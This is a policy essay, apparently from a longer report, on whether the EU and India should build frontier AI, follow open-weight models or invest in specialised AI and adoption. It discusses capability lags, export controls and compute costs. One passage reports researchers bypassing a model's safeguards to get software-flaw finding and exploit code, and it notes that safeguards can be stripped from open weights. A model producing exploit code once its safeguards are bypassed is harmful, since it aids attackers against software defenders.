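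The number was plausible. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and at 33 per cent utilisation the formula above also gives 2.8 million hours. But this was only the cost of V3's official training. It excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated in its report, as well as salaries, chip purchases and the later training that turned V3 into R1. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the full computing bill would have been $25 million to $45 million.

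Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the leaders' whole budgets. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), part of a scenario by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, describes R1 as the moment when Europe drew the comforting conclusion that compute barely mattered. It is fairer to compare R1 with o1, the model it imitated. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A tenfold saving in compute within months is impressive, and about what one would expect from a capable follower.

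*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found the gap smallest around the time of R1 and wider since. The leaders kept adding computing power, while export controls kept DeepSeek from importing the best chips. R1 had a more lasting effect on openness. Several Chinese labs followed DeepSeek in publishing weights, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models.

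### How many months behind

Evaluators usually measure a capability lag by finding the most recent leading model that a follower's model can match and counting the months between the two releases. Results for open-weight models in 2026 range from four to eight months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, gave the longest estimate, eight months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a shorter lag. The autumn figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

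| Test | Follower's model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capability index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

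The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule, under which Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the older leading model was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the rule. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It solved 97 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of a government with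 an interest in the result, but it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably partly because developers tune their models to public tests.

Assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. When government testers had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a task of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

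Mistral is further behind than the leading Chinese developers. It trained its newest model, Large 4, from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is nearly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $29 million at an assumed $5 an hour. Large 4 is competitive in coding, where it is effectively tied with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But it scored 26 on the company's broader Intelligence Index, placing tenth of 23 models, behind the leading Chinese open ones, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, probably on the same version of the index.

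These scores don't convert directly into months, but the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in the autumn's tests and Large 4 trails them overall. Mistral's general lag is therefore probably more than seven months and could be close to a year. That would put it in the upper half of the six-to-twelve-month range that Negele and colleagues estimated for European developers in late 2025.

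### Efficiency also helps the developers with more chips

Critics of the fast-follower view point out that the leaders can use every published shortcut too, so a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Europe 2031 also argues that efficiency and compute compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more shortcuts. The leaders can also pay for the best researchers. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power.

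One reply is that scarcity makes developers inventive. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company with a small training run also risks less by trying an unproven design. But most of the biggest advances, including the first models to reason at length, came from companies with plenty of compute.

A better reply is that a follower doesn't need to close the gap. The fast-follower view is only that a follower can stay about seven months behind, and it will if both sides gain equally. But this works only while the follower's compute grows as fast as the leaders'. Nolan reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, a hundred times as much. Mistral's engineers are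 efficient, but they would need a much larger cluster just to stay as close as they are now.

### Models that the leaders do not release

Published estimates of the lag mostly compare models the public can use. The leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real gap is larger. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The model showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

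The leaders' advantage in unreleased models makes little difference to most buyers, since neither a German machine-tool maker nor its American competitor can use them. It matters more to security services, and to the laboratories themselves if their internal models speed up research. Followers also cannot distil from a model that they cannot query. If the leaders keep back more of their best work, followers could move closer to the best released models while falling further behind the best unreleased ones.

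### If open weights or distillation stop

A follower that depends on other developers' models can lose access to them. A supplier can block accounts that it suspects of distillation, or sell its strongest models only to selected customers. Open weights depend on decisions that companies often reverse. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but the company has since moved towards closed ones, and Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that Alibaba was doing the same. Governments could also restrict access. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Chinese models might face export controls, though he was promoting a rival product. In the Europe 2031 scenario, the United States and China both ban open frontier models after a wave of ransomware attacks.

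It would be hard to cut followers off from foreign models completely. The US and China would both have to act, and a French company now publishes weights too. Distillation needs so little data that a determined follower could probably collect it through many small accounts. Models already on users' machines would keep working, though they would become outdated.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can decide how to use the model and can adapt it to a task. Running it can also be very cheap. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some licences restrict that use, however. Mistral allows commercial use of Large 4, but Maier notes that a company needs a separate licence to offer it as a service, so an Indian cloud provider would need Mistral's permission.

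The weights don't include the training data, the training software or the results of the hundreds of experiments that led to the final design. A developer can improve a downloaded model with its own data and reinforcement learning, but it inherits the model's size, design and most of its knowledge. To make a better base model, it would have to pre-train one without results from its own experiments to guide the design. Sarvam and Mistral face the same limits when they host Chinese models, but Mistral has kept a team that can train a model from scratch. Such a team costs far more than hosting, but a country without one has to wait for others to release a better base model.

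### What a limit on the frontier would do

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

A limit that held for several years would help followers a great deal, because the frontier would stop advancing while they caught up. A developer 8 index points behind that kept improving at 14 points a year would reach the limit in about seven months. The cost of reaching it would also fall by about 2.8-fold a year, so a model that had cost $1 billion to train would cost around $125 million two years later. A budget too small to keep up with an advancing frontier might therefore be enough to reach the limit and stay there.

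But the proposed limits would rise over time, and the leaders could prepare for each increase by buying more chips and finding better methods. They could then reach each new limit soon after it took effect, so a follower would be level with them only during each pause. If the limits applied to the models laboratories released and not to those they trained, the gap between the leaders' internal models and everyone else's could keep growing throughout.

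A rule that demands reliable safeguards might also forbid open release near the limit because, according to AISI, users can remove the protections from an open-weight model and its developer can never withdraw it. Many followers would then lose the models they now start from.

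## The view that dependence is too risky and frontier models must be home-built

If foreign models become unavailable, followers that build on them are stuck, and so are hospitals and ministries that rely on them. Some European and Indian politicians and developers conclude that frontier models must be built at home. They argue that a foreign supplier or its government can withdraw access, that losing access would do grave harm, that a home-built model would be good enough to replace the foreign one, and that nobody abroad could take the home-built model away. Their best evidence so far came from the US government in June 2026.

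### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

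The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. US officials were not persuaded. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, one official told Politico that they had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours.

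On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations. On 30 June he dropped the requirement for all users of both models, and access returned on 1 July.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out his two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation to foreigners of every nationality, which was unprecedented.

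The department had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, and its own published opinions suggested that it was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export if it "releases" the technology, but someone who types a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The department could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a compiled program as an export.

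A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Even a victory might not protect foreign users for long, because a bill already before Congress in June would let the department regulate remote access.

### Reactions in Brussels and New Delhi

The European Commission objected mainly to being treated as a risk. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A day later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, China Daily reported in *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential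 candidate, was blunter, saying that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

In India, Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative" to sovereign AI (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). The government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. It also sought a promise of continued access from the US. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group building supply chains that exclude China. He told the South China Morning Post that US officials had given an assurance that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill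 switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026).

India was still waiting for Mythos 5 in July. The letter of 30 June, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), had ended the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) nevertheless attributes the wait to export restrictions that the US had kept on Mythos 5. A less formal restriction did remain, because Anthropic gave the model only to invited partners and was coordinating with the US government on whom to add. Meanwhile Krishnan's ministry was checking critical code with other models, which he estimated were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos.

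### Home-built models as insurance

The case for building at home resembles a case for buying insurance. A country pays every year for something it hopes not to need. On these grounds alone, the programme is worth its cost if

p × D × r × q > C

Here p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, D is the damage a cut-off would do if the country used the best other model it could get, r is the share of that damage a home-built model would prevent, q is the chance that the home-built model would remain usable, and C is the yearly cost.

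Chip rental prices give a rough figure for C. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, renting the roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $8 billion to $16 billion a year. This estimate uses $12 billion. It also assumes that a cut-off would cost the EU $200 billion, about 1 per cent of its GDP, and that a home-built model would prevent a third of the damage and have a 90 per cent chance of remaining usable. On these assumptions, the programme pays for itself if cut-offs happen at least once every five years. If the damage were ten times as large, once every fifty years would be enough.

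All of these inputs except the chip count are guesses, but the example shows why sensible people disagree so much. The argument is harder to make for India, whose economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. A cut-off would have to do five times as much damage relative to GDP to justify the same programme. Besides providing insurance, a home-built model might earn revenue and make a cut-off less tempting.

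### How likely another cut-off is

The US government can force a withdrawal quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Promises made since then are weak protection. The assurance Krishnan described covers technology already provided, not the next model. One day later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

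The June order is weaker evidence that the US would cut off Europe or India on purpose. The government issued it out of concern about a particular safeguard and reversed it within three weeks, and American customers lost the models too. Deliberately cutting off an ally would cost American companies more.

Delayed access may be the more common problem. In the same month, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to approved partners at the government's request and promised wider release within weeks, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. If that became routine, foreigners might get each American model a month or two after favoured American firms, and a home-built model seven months behind would not solve that problem.

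### What a cut-off would cost

Fable 5 became unavailable after three days on sale, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and most users could go back to Anthropic's previous model. The clearest harm was to people defending computer systems, for whom the newest model matters most. Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the government, warning that it was dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

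The damage would be greater if American models ran payment systems, hospital administration or tax offices, which is roughly what India has in mind. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes Krishnan as saying that anything the country builds into its public services "can't have abrupt cutoffs". Companies that change models may need new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification, so suddenly losing access to a model could stop a regulated service for months even if a decent substitute existed.

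Much of this is avoidable at modest cost. A ministry can design a service to run on several models, test the alternatives in advance and keep one of them on its own machines. But backup suppliers don't help if they are all American and all covered by the order.

### Whether a home-built model could take over

If every American model became unavailable, European and Indian users would still have open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese and only months behind the frontier. A home-built model is useful as a replacement only to the extent that it improves on them. Mistral's newest model does not, so a European company that lost access today would often do better to download a Chinese one. A home-built model would matter more to an army or intelligence service that refuses to run Chinese weights, and to everyone if Chinese developers stopped publishing them.

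The European Commission's expert forum met in April 2026 and considered both building models and securing access to foreign ones. On 15 July, the AI Office published a summary of the findings, which does not represent the Commission's official position. The experts judged non-frontier models to be an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, and advocates of home-built AI can cite this as a reason to aim for the frontier. But the judgement applies equally to a European model that fell short of the frontier, and the experts did not propose relying on one. They wanted the EU to be able to choose and control any frontier model, wherever it came from, and to work with partners that face similar constraints.

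The European Commission summary lists computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities for building frontier models over the next two years. Growth capital, clearer law on the use of copyrighted and personal data for training, and the recruitment of talent come next. The experts stressed that private investment drives frontier AI worldwide, so Europe should first make itself attractive to investors. Some also wanted public money for a few high-risk bets, including alternatives to current methods. The experts recommended ambitious targets for 2030, by which time the frontier will have moved a long way.

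### Foreign permission for chips

A home-built model still depends on chips, and nearly all the suitable ones are American designs. As of December 2026, Indian companies and those in the large EU economies can generally buy them without a US licence, but buyers with a Chinese parent company need one wherever they are located. A rule in force since 19 November also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

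The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears they will be diverted. None of these countries is an American adversary. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so in Singapore an American cloud company can import chips more freely than a local one. If the US extended the rule to India or an EU state, a national laboratory there would need permission for its chips, while an American competitor in the same country would not. The department filed the rule only three days before it took effect.

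The US has twice come close to limiting AI chip exports worldwide. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, ten of them EU members, faced few restrictions. India and the other 17 EU members were in the middle tier, and countries in the bottom tier could buy none of the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could together import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with the US. A company that met strict security requirements could import up to 320,000. Those limits are about 8, 16 and 52 per cent of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the American leaders, was using at the end of 2025, so no developer in India or Poland could have matched it.

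The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but by June 2026 it had not formally repealed or replaced it (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Meanwhile, it drafted its own rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. According to Capital Brief, exports of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced a light review, while any company with more than 200,000 of the chips in one country would have needed security commitments from the host government and investment in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

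So a home-built model would still depend on American permission, though a chip embargo would take effect slowly. The laboratory could use the time to improve its methods and negotiate, perhaps by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, but it would fall further behind every year that the leaders added chips and it could not. Owning the model gives the laboratory a year or two to find another supplier, though no other supplier is currently as good.

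### The "digital colony" argument

Some Indian advocates would want home-built models even if the US promised never to cut anyone off. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, made their case at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). When Indians use a foreign model, he argued, their queries leave the country and help train it. The model improves, more Indians use it, and more data leaves. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this to colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth. He does not think India should be proud of being ChatGPT's largest user. He also wants models built from the start for Indian languages and speech, since most AI is designed for English first.

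The comparison captures a real worry, that India will supply the raw material and the customers while the profits and the skilled work stay abroad. But unlike cotton shipped to Lancashire, Indian data remains available to Indian developers after a foreign company has copied it. India could also stop the export of its users' queries without building a frontier model, either by running open-weight models on Indian servers or by requiring foreign companies to keep the queries in India.

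Raghavan's company, Sarvam, sells the alternative he recommends. But it had also just opened a service that lets customers run foreign models as well as its own on chips in India. This suggests that even a company committed to sovereign AI expects its customers to want imported models for some time.

### A jointly owned laboratory

No European government could easily pay for a frontier developer alone, so some researchers propose a public laboratory jointly owned by several countries. People often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. The institution would also do safety research and work with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

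Computing would cost the $8 billion to $16 billion a year estimated above, excluding salaries and any growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* mentions an Indian proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion, which would cover about a third to two-thirds of that computing cost. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, which is poorly suited to costs that multiply every year.

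Governing a joint laboratory could be as hard as funding it. The members would have to decide where to put the data centres, whether to publish the weights, whether armies may use them and who may sell services based on them. Physicists at the original CERN rarely face such choices because they mostly share their results and have no customers. The laboratory would also create a new dependence unless every member held its own copy of the weights. An Indian ministry using a model on a server in France would depend on France's continued goodwill, though that may be easier to count on than America's.

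Another objection, suggested by the expert forum's emphasis on private investment, is that a public laboratory would compete with companies such as Mistral for chips and researchers. It would also have no revenue to pay for its next model unless it sold services. CFG itself lists the laboratory as a long-term project rather than one of its six most urgent actions, and the laboratory would first need special zones where developers can get permits and build data centres quickly. This order makes sense because a laboratory without chips could do little frontier work, but the laboratory would then start late in a race that the forum's experts thought could be decided within two years.

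### Whether another contender would make AI safer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI object to any new frontier developer, however well governed. Testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, and a developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to do less of it. CFG describes a future in which competition between the US and China takes priority over safety. A European or Indian contender might add to the pressure.

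A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose that n equally capable developers each divide their effort between speed and safety. A developer's chance of finishing first is its share of everyone's effort on speed. The chance that its system is safe is the fraction of its own effort that it devoted to safety. If each cares only about finishing first with a safe system, each will devote this fraction to safety:

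s = n / (2n − 1)

A lone developer can devote everything to safety. The share devoted to safety falls to 67 per cent with two developers, 56 per cent with five and 55 per cent with six. Most of the drop comes when the second developer enters, and the frontier already has several. A follower seven months behind should add even less pressure than a developer level with the leaders, because the leaders don't expect it to win.

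But the model omits some reasons for concern. Governments might treat a race between states as a matter of national survival and take shortcuts that a company would not. Each new frontier laboratory also gives spies another place to steal weights. And if developers tried to agree on a limit, as OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed, every developer able to break it would have to join. These risks are small while a contender trails and grow as it catches up, so they would be largest if the project succeeded.

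Supporters of another pole reply that a world with very few suppliers is also dangerous. In June a letter from one official cut off users worldwide from a product. A government or company with a large lead in AI could attach political or commercial conditions to access, and countries without an alternative would have to accept them. CFG's scenario of a market dominated by a few firms raises the same fear. Another supplier would give those countries an alternative. China already offers one, so a European or Indian pole would add most for countries that trust neither the US nor China. It would do little for citizens who feared their own government's use of AI, since that government would gain power.

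The two sides are partly arguing about the same power, the ability to withdraw a model. The US government withdrew Fable 5 because it believed that the safeguards had failed. Anthropic disputed that, but a future model might really be dangerous. If a European equivalent were on sale, withdrawing the American one would protect nobody. Another source of frontier models would reduce the harm from unjustified withdrawals, but it would also make justified ones less effective unless the governments involved had agreed beforehand on when to withdraw a model.

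CFG wants Europe to help with such agreements by developing ways to track chips and keep tamper-evident records of their use, and by acting as a trusted third party between rivals. It also wants Europe to train its own frontier models. These two aims conflict, because the US and China would have less reason to trust an inspector that was also a competitor.

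## The view that specialised AI and wide adoption matter more

A country can gain from AI without building frontier models. Some economists and officials think the EU and India should leave those models to others and spend their money on vertical AI, which is built for one industry or task, and on spreading existing models through firms, hospitals and public offices. Vertical AI takes little computing power to develop. It can also draw on data the leading laboratories lack, such as the records of European factories and India's recordings of its many languages.

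### The case for staying below the frontier

Martens (2024) made the case early in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. He put the cost of 600,000 Nvidia chips, the number Meta reportedly planned to use, at $18 billion, more than twice the €7 billion budget of the EU's supercomputer network for 2021 to 2027. Even with the chips, a European start-up would lack a large existing business in which to use its model, such as Google's search or Microsoft's office software. Firms also take years to absorb a new technology. Martens therefore expected most productivity growth to come from smaller, specialised models, which Europeans could build on existing general models.

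Some of his figures now look too pessimistic. He assumed that AI chips lose all their value in less than a year, but chip rental prices rose 30 per cent in early 2026. His point about customers has held up better, since revenue now pays for much of the computing at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Caudron makes a more recent version of this argument in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to the Europe 2031 scenario. He compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari, which would not help someone trying to improve public transport in Paris. He thinks the previous model is good enough for the vast majority of tasks, so Europe should compete on how well it uses AI. He also objects that the data centres full of Nvidia chips that Europe 2031 calls for would deepen Europe's dependence on the United States. But his own plan has the same weakness, because a hospital that runs an open-weight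 model on its own machines also needs chips.

The Indian government reached a similar conclusion in January 2026, in the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. Its economists judged that closing the gap at the frontier would carry "prohibitive fiscal costs" and preferred AI systems for particular sectors. They also warned against simply buying foreign products, saying that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. Business Today's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026) reports that they wanted Indian developers to build on the country's digital identity and payment systems. They also wanted developers to use India's varied data on health, farming and finance, which Entrepreneur India's *Economic Survey 2025-26 Outlines India’s Approach to AI and the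 Way Forward* describes as an underused asset.

The Survey also warns that in a country with abundant labour, companies that adopt AI quickly may displace workers faster than they can find new jobs. India's large IT services industry is especially exposed, because foreign clients may no longer need to send it their routine work. The government's economists therefore want to encourage adoption but also influence its pace.

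Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, gave India similar advice in October, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). He recommended spreading existing applications, adapting open models to local conditions, and pursuing frontier work only where India has an advantage. The World Bank estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to India's labour productivity growth over the next decade, depending on how fast the country deploys it and what else it invests in. After ten years, output per worker would be between about 1 and 8 per cent higher. In an economy of roughly €3.6 trillion, the difference between those outcomes is worth about €250 billion a year.

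Renting enough chips to match the smallest American frontier developer would cost roughly $12 billion a year. The comparison favours adoption but is a little unfair, because nobody knows how much public money it would take to move India from the bottom of the range to the top.

### How a company builds a vertical product

Suppose a German machine-tool maker wants an assistant that diagnoses faults in the machines it has sold. The company starts by renting or downloading a general model. It may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as past fault reports paired with the correct diagnoses. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model how to respond but less well for teaching it facts that change often, so the company keeps its manuals and service records in a searchable database. When a technician asks a question, software finds the relevant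 pages and passes them to the model with the question.

The company also gives the model tools, which are programs it can call to read a machine's sensor log or book a repair. Before release, engineers test the whole product on several hundred past faults with known causes.

| Part of the product | Who controls it | What happens if a foreign supplier withdraws its model |
|---|---|---|
| Rented general model | The supplier | The product stops until the company connects another model |
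| Downloaded general model | The company, within the licence | The product keeps working, but the model ages |
| Fine-tuned version of a rented model | Usually the supplier, which stores the weights | The company keeps its examples and repeats the training on another model |
| Database of manuals and records | The company | It works with the next model |
| Tools | The company | They need small adjustments |
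| Test cases | The company | They show which replacement is good enough |

Fine-tuning takes very little computing. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples would therefore take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 55,000 times as much to train V3. On Nvidia's H800 chips at a third of their peak speed, this fine-tuning would take about 50 chip-hours and cost roughly $150 at $3 per chip-hour. A company would spend far more on engineers to prepare the examples.

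The saving applies only to development. Inference for tens of millions of users takes many chips, so a country that adopts AI widely must still have data centres or rent capacity abroad.

### A machine-tool maker and a voice service

A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows why supporters of adoption worry less about having the best model. Suppose the machine-tool maker's customers run 1,000 machines, each machine breaks down twice a year, and each breakdown costs €5,000, for a total of €10 million a year. The assistant predicts 60 per cent of the breakdowns, and technicians arrive in time to prevent half of those, which saves €3 million. With the same repair service, a newer model that predicts 70 per cent would save €3.5 million. If the company kept the old model but reorganised its repair service to reach 80 per cent of the predicted breakdowns in time, the saving would be €4.8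 million.

Better data could help as well. If a fault affects one machine in 2,000 each year, this company sees it once every two years, too rarely to learn from it. Twenty such companies that pooled their records would see it ten times a year. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes expanding Manufacturing-X, a German data-sharing initiative, across Europe for this purpose, and pooling anonymised patient records too. It is hard to persuade rivals to share information that may reveal how their products fail. The EU passed a law on sharing health data in 2025, but critics fear that complying with it will be too burdensome.

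India already has large-scale voice services. Callers who cannot read, or who read only Tamil, can use them by speaking. One model turns the speech into text, another works out the request and looks up the answer, and a third reads the reply aloud. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reports that the start-up Sarvam provides the technology for voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. Across all its customers, the company says it handles more than two million conversations a day and transcribes over 500,000 hours of audio a month. It has also digitised more than 35 million pages.

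These volumes show that people and companies want such services. To judge their value, the government would also need to know how often callers got the right answer in each language and how many avoided a trip to an office. Belinga notes that many promising Indian projects in health and education still operate in only one state or remain at the project stage.

### How widely firms and workers use AI

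Adoption rates vary greatly with what a survey counts. The Economic Survey cites a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 firms worldwide, in which 88 per cent used AI for at least one business function. Only 7 per cent of those users had deployed it fully. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes many smaller firms and found that 20 per cent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier.

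*The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. Belinga, however, calls Indian adoption "not broad based", and the World Bank estimates that only 14 per cent of Indian workers have jobs where AI can complement their work. The 41 per cent figure probably describes office workers, who are a minority in India.

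The EU spends much less on adoption than on computing. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) reports that the EU's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 offers about €1 billion for eleven sectors, an average of about €90 million each. Up to €4.12 billion of EU money goes to the AI gigafactories. Open Future suggests concentrating on two or three sectors. It warns that the gigafactories might have to rent capacity to the large foreign companies that the EU wants to depend on less if they don't have enough European customers.

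More money may not speed up adoption by much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but argue that its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

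If a hospital needs three years to introduce an AI system, it hardly matters that the model it first chose was seven months behind the frontier, but the lag may matter more once the system is running. A hospital that has connected its records, trained its staff and written its tests can switch to a better model fairly quickly, so successful adopters will notice the difference between models most. Europe 2031 assumes that AI's effects will arrive in years rather than decades. If so, slow organisations are in more danger than Caudron suggests, though a European frontier model would not help them adopt AI faster.

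### Whether specialised models keep their edge

A general model can overtake a specialised one even if its developers never aimed at that speciality. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that sells a model specialised in a skill such as drafting contracts therefore risks losing its advantage whenever a new general model comes out.

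The machine-tool maker is safer because its advantage is information, such as what happened inside a customer's machine last week. A general model cannot infer this, however well it reasons, unless someone gives it the data. When a better general model appears, the company can connect it to the same database and sell a better product.

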